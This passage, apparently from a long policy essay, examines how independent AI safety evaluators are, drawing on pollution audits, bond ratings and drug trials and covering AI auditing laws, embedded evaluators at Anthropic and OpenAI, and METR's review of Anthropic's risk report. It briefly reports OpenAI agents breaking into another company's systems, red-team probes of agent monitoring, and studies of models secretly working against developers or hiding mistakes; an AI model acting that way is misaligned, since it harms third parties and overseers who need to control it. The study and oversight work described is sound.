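Some of this should apply to AI. A second evaluator can rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model, much as a college could sample the same chimney ten days later. But no single measurement can confirm a developer's claim that its safeguards are adequate, so it would be hard to tie an evaluator's pay to accuracy on that question. An AI evaluator may also need weeks to learn a company's systems, while Gujarat's auditors visited each plant for about three days a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they have a lot to learn about each client.

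The plants cleaned up because the regulator would act on what the auditors found. An AI developer that makes its own release decision faces no such threat from an evaluator's findings.

### When borrowers began paying for their ratings

A bond rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier, as Jiang and colleagues explain in a summary of their work.

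Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. When investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to the level of Moody's. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, which Jiang and colleagues identified by higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

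If S&P had been too harsh on some borrowers, raising their ratings would have made those ratings more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became better and faster at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. This may be because borrowers share more information with agencies they hire. AI developers likewise tend to give more access to evaluators they have chosen. A rule that bars developers from hiring evaluators could therefore make the evaluators more independent but less well informed, unless it also guarantees access.

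Both findings could be right. S&P might have learned more about borrowers in general and still been lenient with those that paid it most. Duflo and colleagues cite a later comparison by Strobl and Xia that supports the suspicion of leniency. In it, an agency paid by issuers gave higher ratings than one paid by investors, and the gap was wider when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. None of this evidence comes from a randomised experiment, though comparing ratings of the same company or bond rules out many other explanations.

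A different payer may bias an evaluation in a different direction. Investors who pay for credit ratings also have interests. For example, someone who already owns a company's bonds would like their rating to go up. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises preliminary evidence that raters lean towards what suits the paying investor's position, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. In AI, a business that has built its products on a model might want the model to pass, while a foundation worried about AI might find an alarming report more useful.

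### Why drug companies can run their own trials

In drug approval, the interested party pays for nearly all the research. The company designs the trials, pays the hospitals that run them and analyses the results. The regulator is independent because it can check this work and makes the final decision itself. The FDA receives the data on individual patients as well as the trial plans, so its own statisticians can redo the analysis, and it can send inspectors to the hospitals.

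That is how the FDA could reach a much less favourable verdict on the antidepressant trials than the journals suggested, even though the drugs' makers had supplied the evidence.

Drug companies also pay the FDA a fee when they apply for approval. But they owe it even if the agency rejects the drug, and they can't take their application to a more lenient American regulator, so the FDA faces little of the pressure that individual clients put on Gujarat's auditors. The industry as a whole can still put some pressure on the agency, because Congress renews the fees every five years, after the agency negotiates with companies over how quickly it will review their drugs.

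The arrangement has other limits. Inspectors visit only a fraction of trial sites. The regulator can object to a weak comparator or a short trial, but it can't know what a better trial would have shown. A trial large enough to show a benefit can still be too small to reveal a rare harm.

These limits are easier to tolerate in medicine because drug approval can be reversed. In 2023 the FDA withdrew its approval of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, more than three years after a follow-up trial had found no benefit. The process was slow, but it ended the sales. No regulator could withdraw published model weights from use, so a system copied from medicine would need a higher standard of evidence before approving their release.

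### Licensed auditors whom developers hire

Reformers have proposed several arrangements for AI, and they differ in which of Gujarat's problems they fix.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What an evaluator risks by being too lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant | Its certificate, in theory |
| Gujarat's experiment | The researchers, at random | A central pool | A failed recheck and, later, lower pay |
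| Licensed private auditors | The developer | The developer | Its licence |
| A common fund | The fund | Developers together | Future work from the fund |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer chooses the insurer | The developer, through premiums | The insurer's own money |
| A government evaluator | The government | Taxpayers | Its reputation |

In the most prominent American proposals, the government licenses private auditors, often called independent verification organisations, and developers choose which one to hire. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* sets out the case for this arrangement. Government agencies understand the systems less well than the companies building them, and fixed rules quickly go out of date. Private auditors are closer to the technology, and competition is supposed to keep their methods current. The FRONTIER Act, a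 bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors who would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law for a trial with up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it from liability.

The essay objects that the developer picks and pays the auditor. Licensing auditors does little if nobody checks their work. In Gujarat's old system, the audited firms also picked and paid their auditors, who needed certificates and could lose them. Even so, 29% of the readings were false reports of compliance.

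*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that policymakers create an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. It also recommends standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. If the new body regularly repeated some of the auditors' tests, it would supply the rechecks that Gujarat's old system lacked. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators such as METR and Transluce, which could gain business from a larger auditing industry. The paper does describe having the client pay as a problem, and calls for urgent work on alternatives.

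They model the new body on the one that has overseen the auditors of American companies since the scandals of the early 2000s. In the most famous case, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron. Congress gave the oversight body the power to inspect and fine auditors, but companies still hire and pay them. Three former heads of the US financial regulator argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

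AI auditors might behave better than Gujarat's because there are fewer of them. In Gujarat, more than 30 firms competed in each year of the experiment, largely on price. A well-known AI evaluator has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors in a concentrated market have better incentives, but they take recent American history as evidence that those incentives aren't enough without oversight. Having few evaluators also makes it less practical to choose one by lottery. If only four organisations can test a model for biological risks and two of them have worked for its developer, the lottery has only two left to choose from.

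### A common fund

Under a plan Tech Policy Press published in 2025, the leading AI companies would pay into a shared fund. The fund, rather than any one company, would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Evaluators would have to rotate after a set period with one company and would have a protected way to report interference.

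This comes closer to the Gujarat experiment, because a developer that received a harsh report couldn't hire a different evaluator next time. But the plan lacks the experiment's random rechecks. The fund could add them by paying a second evaluator to repeat a fifth of the tests, without telling the first evaluator which ones.

A more serious weakness is that the companies could stop contributing. Under the plan, an independent non-profit would run the fund, and the industry's own Frontier Model Forum would bring in the founding members and the first money. If membership were voluntary, a developer could leave after a damaging report, and the fund's managers would know it. Gujarat's plants couldn't leave, because the regulator had ordered them to use the assigned auditors. They also paid nothing into the pool, which the researchers funded with money raised for the study. The experiment therefore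 provides little evidence about a fund that depends on the companies being tested. A compulsory levy would be closer to what Duflo and colleagues tested, especially if the law also gave the evaluators access to the models.

### Insurers with money at stake

After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, a group of business owners founded an association that both inspected and insured boilers. If its inspectors missed a fault, the association could have to pay for the damage. The Institute for Law and AI wants to give AI evaluators a similar incentive by making developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers could lose their own money if they misjudged the risk.

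This has an advantage over licensing. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would have to pay for its leniency. The accuracy bonuses in Gujarat worked on the same principle, and auditors seem to have responded to them.

The incentive fails for the largest harms, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. An insurer with $2 billion would lose all of it in a disaster, but its expected loss is only $2 million, so it could profitably charge a premium of $3 million. An insurer with $100 million has an expected loss of only $100,000 and could charge less. Without a minimum capital requirement, competition would favour the insurers with the least capital.

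Insurers also learn from claims, and catastrophes are too rare to teach them much. The hope in Tech Policy Press' plan is that insurers will eventually reward good testing with lower premiums, but the plan says this is hard to arrange for global harms that affect everyone at once. According to Brundage and colleagues, some insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, which suggests they are reluctant to cover them. Compulsory insurance could work well for data leaks or faulty medical advice, where claims are frequent and affordable. It would add little protection against the worst outcomes of a decision to publish a model's weights.

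### When the evaluator works for the government

A publicly funded evaluator does not depend on developers' fees, but governments also have interests. The American evaluation centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. In November 2026, two former officials claimed that its staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

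The centre was already in a weak position. It had no permanent leader, after one director lost the job within days in April and the next resigned a few months later. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Critics fear that officials could soften or bury the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. President Trump wants the United States to dominate AI, so the White House may not welcome a finding that an American model is too dangerous to release. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The former officials spoke anonymously, and the report gives no example of anyone changing a result. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

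The halt in publication is easier to verify and may matter more. Researchers could compare the FDA's verdicts on antidepressants with the published trials only because they had the agency's files. If the AI centre keeps its results private, nobody outside can tell whether political pressure has affected them. A fixed budget, a leader whom the president can't easily dismiss, and a duty to publish would help, although some details of dangerous capabilities would have to stay secret.

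### What the law requires so far

Illinois has the strongest rule in the United States. Its law SB 315 will require each large frontier developer to retain an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 at the earliest. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and must assess the company's internal controls and compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report.

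The developer still hires the auditor. The ban on financial interests presumably doesn't cover the audit fee, since otherwise no auditor could be paid, so the auditor will still want to be hired again the next year. According to DLA Piper (2026), the audit covers compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, and developers write those frameworks themselves. An honest auditor could therefore find that a company had fully complied with a weak framework. A yearly audit may also come months after an irreversible release.

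California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, requires a state agency to create a system for designating independent verification organisations by 2028. The law's text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations take payment "at reasonable market rates" from the companies they assess, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result and the companies don't control them. This stops a developer from buying a favourable report, but not from rehiring an organisation that gave it one before. A market rate also doesn't guarantee good work, since the rate in Gujarat was too low to pay for the measurements.

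No developer has to use one of these organisations, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. But developers have some reason to take part, because a court can consider an audit as evidence if somebody later sues over harm, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law will have to join a public register, and people will be able to report misconduct. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must turn down work if a financial or other relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also can't seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Without that rule, an auditor who hopes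 to join the company can audit it leniently and apply the day after the audit ends.

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code sets out when their most advanced models need independent evaluation. The developer finds and appoints the evaluator, and it can skip independent evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches and finds nobody qualified.

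The White House Accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is weaker still. The news agency's report at the time, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, described commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and by November the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor compliance.

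None of these laws or agreements assigns evaluators at random or pays them from a common pool. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but the Associated Press points out that developers can limit such evaluators' access and dismiss them.

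## How independent are the evaluators now working inside AI companies?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, whether or not its rivals did the same. He wanted them to check that developers follow the safety practices they announce, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies also promised evaluators freedom to publish. Reuters reports that Amodei wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

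Until March, most outside evaluators had tested models through an API. They could find out whether a model would help with an attack, but not whether the developer would notice if the model misbehaved on the company's own computers. That month, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research later did a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, and METR reported in October that the pair had also found new vulnerabilities.

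Evaluators with access to training records can also spot a misleading test result. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists shutdown, an evaluator needs this access to tell whether the developer trained it for that test.

### What the evaluators asked for

The conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, are more specific than either pledge:

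- No AI company should own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds.
- The evaluator should have full editorial control. The company can redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only for a limited time.
- Evaluators should see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments can see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They should also be able to speak to relevant staff one-on-one.
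- Companies should host several evaluators, allow them to publish their disagreements, and let them speak directly to the board.
- Evaluators should have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that they can count on even after an unflattering report.

The letter's conditions allow a developer to pay the evaluator a flat fee for each report, even though the evaluator would want to be hired again.

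The signatories include well-known academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, but also staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which stand to gain access and funding if companies agree to the letter's conditions. Those conditions would also limit the business these evaluators could accept, so the letter isn't purely self-serving.

### The October negotiations

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking much more control over publication than their pledges suggested. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets or that evaluators would take information to rivals. Proposals included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same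 time. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position with some evaluators.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacted confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

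The sources were anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of their account. A right to redact can matter almost as much as a right to approve, because the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, an evaluator might find that a certain training method teaches a model to hide its mistakes. The developer may have good commercial reasons to keep the method secret, but readers who don't know the method can't judge how serious the finding is or whether other models have the same problem.

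### The terms each evaluator got

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, and OpenAI announced its own on 16 November. The French technology site Clubic and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describe Anthropic's terms. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, quotes at length from the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models deceive their developers.

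| Evaluator | Who pays | What it can see | Which staff it can interview | Who approves publication | What the company can redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR reports no funding from the big AI companies, but gets free use of their models | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with it | METR; no company veto | Narrow categories fixed in advance |
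| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR | Unclear | Anthropic reserves approval for new evaluators | Unclear |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | Code, data, models and training results relevant to four agreed claims | Staff OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest others | Apollo, after redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings just for being unfavourable |
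| METR at OpenAI | As at Anthropic | Models and records from one large training run | None listed | METR, after redaction | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear; no paid evaluations as of November | Selected models, and OpenAI's alignment tests and results | Researchers who can provide context | Transluce, after redaction | Confidential information, including results on internal-only models |
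| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Internal workings of models during training | Unclear | Goodfire, after redaction, though it reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to the Forum's conditions. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems. If they think a redaction goes too far, they can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. The main gap is access to model architecture, which the Forum's letter doesn't exempt. Anthropic worries about leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it will generally try to share architectural details when there is a strong reason.

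The six also work separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six are doing. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for METR to notice when two developers have the same weakness.

Six Apollo researchers are working inside OpenAI for four months, on narrower terms. They will study whether a model might secretly work against its developers, and assess four claims: that training didn't reward such behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything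 merely because it looks bad.

Apollo's rules on conversations are stricter. If an employee mentions that OpenAI ran a test twice and dropped the first result, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is a useful protection, but it applies only if the conversation takes place. When an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, so that employee can't raise a concern with Apollo in private.

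Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, looks more like a contractor than an auditor. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and will publish what it learns as the work progresses. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. That suggests Goodfire doesn't badly need OpenAI's money, but its job is still to help OpenAI train better models.

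OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Evaluators can't always do this. When Adan and colleagues applied the AEF-1 standard to earlier evaluations, the contracts were confidential, so they had to judge independence from outward signs.

### Accenture's two roles

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business that the consulting firm Accenture bought this year, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner, so the appointment is a good test of the Forum's rule against other significant commercial business. Faculty's work will include simulating attacks on models, checking whether they behave as intended, and testing their safeguards. Clubic reports that Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

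Anthropic's criteria for an evaluator include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally, but Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. It describes this as an arrangement for the first phase and thinks the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work. It also says new partners start with less access and less freedom to publish until they have shown that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were "critical".

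The fee alone doesn't break the Forum's rules, because nobody has reported that it depends on the findings. The partnership is a bigger problem because Accenture could lose other business with Anthropic, as well as the evaluation work, if Faculty published a damaging report. Enron's auditor similarly had consulting fees to lose. The Forum's letter doesn't define "significant", so Accenture could argue that the partnership is small relative to its total revenue, but it can still matter a great deal to the managers responsible for it.

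For now, Anthropic's right to approve Faculty's reports is a stronger reason to doubt them than the partnership is. As long as Faculty needs approval, readers will see only the reports that Anthropic was willing to release, and won't know whether there were others. SecureBio is also on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access and needs permission to publish, though it takes no part in the partnership. Evaluators on the second level can publish without permission, subject to redactions, and METR is the only one on the third. Anthropic has said it will consider promoting SecureBio after its current review. If Anthropic promotes Faculty, the partnership will become the main reason to doubt Faculty's reports.

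### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI's November terms disappointed many of the people who had welcomed Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the evaluators had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* includes her criticism and OpenAI's response. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, the main reason Amodei wanted embedded evaluators.

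Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of an evaluator's team, and that it set different terms for each evaluator. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it also has an interest. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. METR had wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI agreed to an assessment of its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

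OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and said it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask OpenAI to confirm things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access is deep and covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

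The critics are right about the pledge, because an employee can normally read internal messages and talk to a colleague without asking permission. But the November terms may still be a first step towards keeping it. Transluce's six-week assessment could lead to another of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed to a second, broader assessment of the company's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope. If those assessments don't happen, or come with the same limits, it will be much harder to believe that the November terms were a first step.

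The criticism was sharper because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with an outside investigation at the company. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that the three had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified.

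All three researchers see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled that in the week he left, outside evaluators were still negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

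People outside the company cannot judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company can have legitimate reasons to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets. But employees who saw three colleagues dismissed over information given to outsiders may be more guarded with the next evaluator. Clear written rules on what staff can tell evaluators would help both sides.

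### AEF-1 and its loopholes

The Forum offers its AEF-1 standard as an example of how to turn such conditions into formal rules, and METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use it. Staff from all three evaluators helped write the December 2025 version, which Kalkar and colleagues cite.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard would let through evaluators with serious conflicts of interest. He is right that the checklist misses recent employment. Its question is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no. He found that a METR report evaluating OpenAI credited a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to METR, and that the report's checklist didn't mention the earlier job. By comparison, the journal *PNAS*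 asks authors to declare interests from the previous four years.

The checklist's question about simultaneous employment also doesn't cover job offers. METR accurately answered "No" to it, although one member of its team was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company. METR doesn't seem to have hidden the talks, since Bak-Coleman's source for them is the disclosure section of METR's own assessment. Section 2.4 of AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts of interest clearly, which ought to cover a job offer. But an evaluator who only works through the checklist might not disclose one, and disclosure doesn't remove the person from the team.

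Bak-Coleman also points out that section 2.2 bars only the developer whose system is being evaluated from controlling the evaluator. It doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor, which might benefit from a harsh report. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but section 2.2 would not bar the arrangement. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations deal with a similar problem by letting experts with ties to a competitor join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

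He makes a similar complaint about donors, who can own shares in AI companies without the standard requiring anyone to disclose it. Section 2.2 doesn't cover this, because a donor who owns shares in a developer isn't the developer. The general disclosure rule could cover it, but only if the evaluator knows about the shares and considers them relevant. Transluce discloses how much of its revenue comes from AI companies' employees, which partly closes this gap, but a wealthy donor who owns a large stake in a developer and has never worked for one could still go unmentioned.

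In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman describes a wider network in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks whether anyone would trust an oil-industry watchdog with the same connections. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also considers METR too close to Anthropic because both have ties to the AI safety movement.

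These connections are a good reason for detailed disclosure, but we can't predict from them which way an evaluator will lean, because donors may want different things.

The evaluators' main reply is that they have rules. After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved with the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. METR, which says the big AI companies don't fund it, asks whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading about a staff member's conflicts in full. Unlike the checklist, that test covers recent jobs and job offers, but METR applies it to itself. Apollo described its policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), and Transluce has one too.

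### Wanting to be invited back

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's wish to be invited back. This is the hardest conflict to remove, because it affects even evaluators who take no money from developers. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need developers' fees, but it can't study their internal systems without their permission. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs another evaluator, Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

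The investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, shows how a company's control over access can affect a report. OpenAI first invited two METR employees and a Redwood researcher for two days, and eventually gave them six days over three visits. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Because there was so much material, they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. METR says it takes no funding from the big AI companies, which suggests that OpenAI paid it no fee.

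OpenAI redacted some confidential information from the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings, said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

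Even an evaluator who cares only about safety can worry about not being invited back. Suppose a blunt report would cut the chance of another invitation from 90% to 60%, and each visit has a one in three chance of uncovering a serious flaw. The blunt report then has a 10% chance of preventing a visit that would have found one. The evaluator might soften a few sentences to avoid that. But if evaluators make the same choice in every report, readers will consistently underestimate the problems.

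Evaluators could end up too lenient even if none of them ever softened a finding. Suppose four evaluators are equally competent and honest, but some tend to read ambiguous evidence more favourably than others. If a developer can tell which is the most lenient and keeps inviting that one back, the evaluator inside the company will be about one standard deviation more lenient than the average of the four. The developer might even believe it chose that evaluator for being easy to work with.

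There is some evidence that developers will invite back an evaluator that criticises them, at least when it is one of the best known and turning it away would attract attention. METR (2026) concluded in May that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in October Anthropic gave METR the deepest access of any evaluator. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR after METR found holes in the company's monitoring. A small, little-known evaluator may be less likely to be invited back.

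The Forum addresses some of this in its letter by asking for several evaluators and for funding that continues after an unwelcome report. Agreeing on long-term access in advance would also help, because an evaluator with a two-year agreement has less to fear from writing a harsh report in its third month than one whose six weeks are about to end. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also recommends that developers give evaluators a specific reason whenever they refuse a request for information.

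Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders' access still depends on the developer's discretion, and even a long agreement eventually expires. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison isn't perfect. A bank can't choose its examiners or send them away because it disliked their last report.

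## What did outsiders find when they checked Anthropic's own risk report?

In August 2026 Anthropic published its second risk report, which was 186 pages long and covered February to July. One part discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR later compared that part with a private version and with internal data. Outsiders can rarely compare what an interested party published with what it wrote in private.

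Anthropic's researchers use its models to write code and run experiments. If the models speed up work on the next model, and that model helps even more, the company has less time to check each one before starting on its successor. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that Anthropic therefore set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one year. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. The threshold is an early warning, so crossing it commits the company to security work but not to a pause.

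### Which answer would have suited Anthropic?

In August, "not yet" was the convenient answer because it gave Anthropic more time to finish the security work. The company was also preparing to go public. It filed its prospectus on 26 October and its shares began trading on 19 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic down relative to its competitors and cost it revenue.

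But Anthropic also had reasons to report a high figure. Investors like to hear that a company's research is accelerating, and Amodei was about to argue that the whole industry should slow down because AI was increasingly building AI. Someone who knew only what Anthropic stood to gain couldn't have predicted whether it would exaggerate the speed-up or play it down.

### Just below two

Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less sure in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference, using METR's account of the private version.

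| Text | Size of the speed-up | Had Anthropic crossed the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Public report, August | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Anthropic did not believe so |
| Private version, August | Central estimate just below 2, and more likely too high than too low | "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's review, November | One of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97 | Plausibly, yes |

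METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. If the central estimate was also 1.97, with a typical error of 0.3 in either direction, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce the chance somewhat, but few people who read "not yet" would have guessed even 30%. Similarly, Cochrane found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored drug trials than in other trials.

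Anthropic has a reasonable defence. Nothing dangerous happens between 1.97 and 2.03. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026; "R&D" is research and development), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, even though it thought the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic also gave METR the private version and let METR publish the comparison, although Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public.

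But an early warning is useful only if the company gives it early. When tests in other areas were ambiguous, Anthropic had assumed that a model was over the threshold. In August its estimate was just short of the threshold, and it told the public that the threshold had not been reached.

METR's review also came late, on 5 November, nearly four months after the date of the models it covered. By then, Anthropic had finished training two more unreleased models, one in August or September and the other in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR took part because Anthropic had invited it, and Anthropic's policy had not triggered a formal outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one but hadn't, as Mowshowitz noted in his commentary on the August report (thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

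### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

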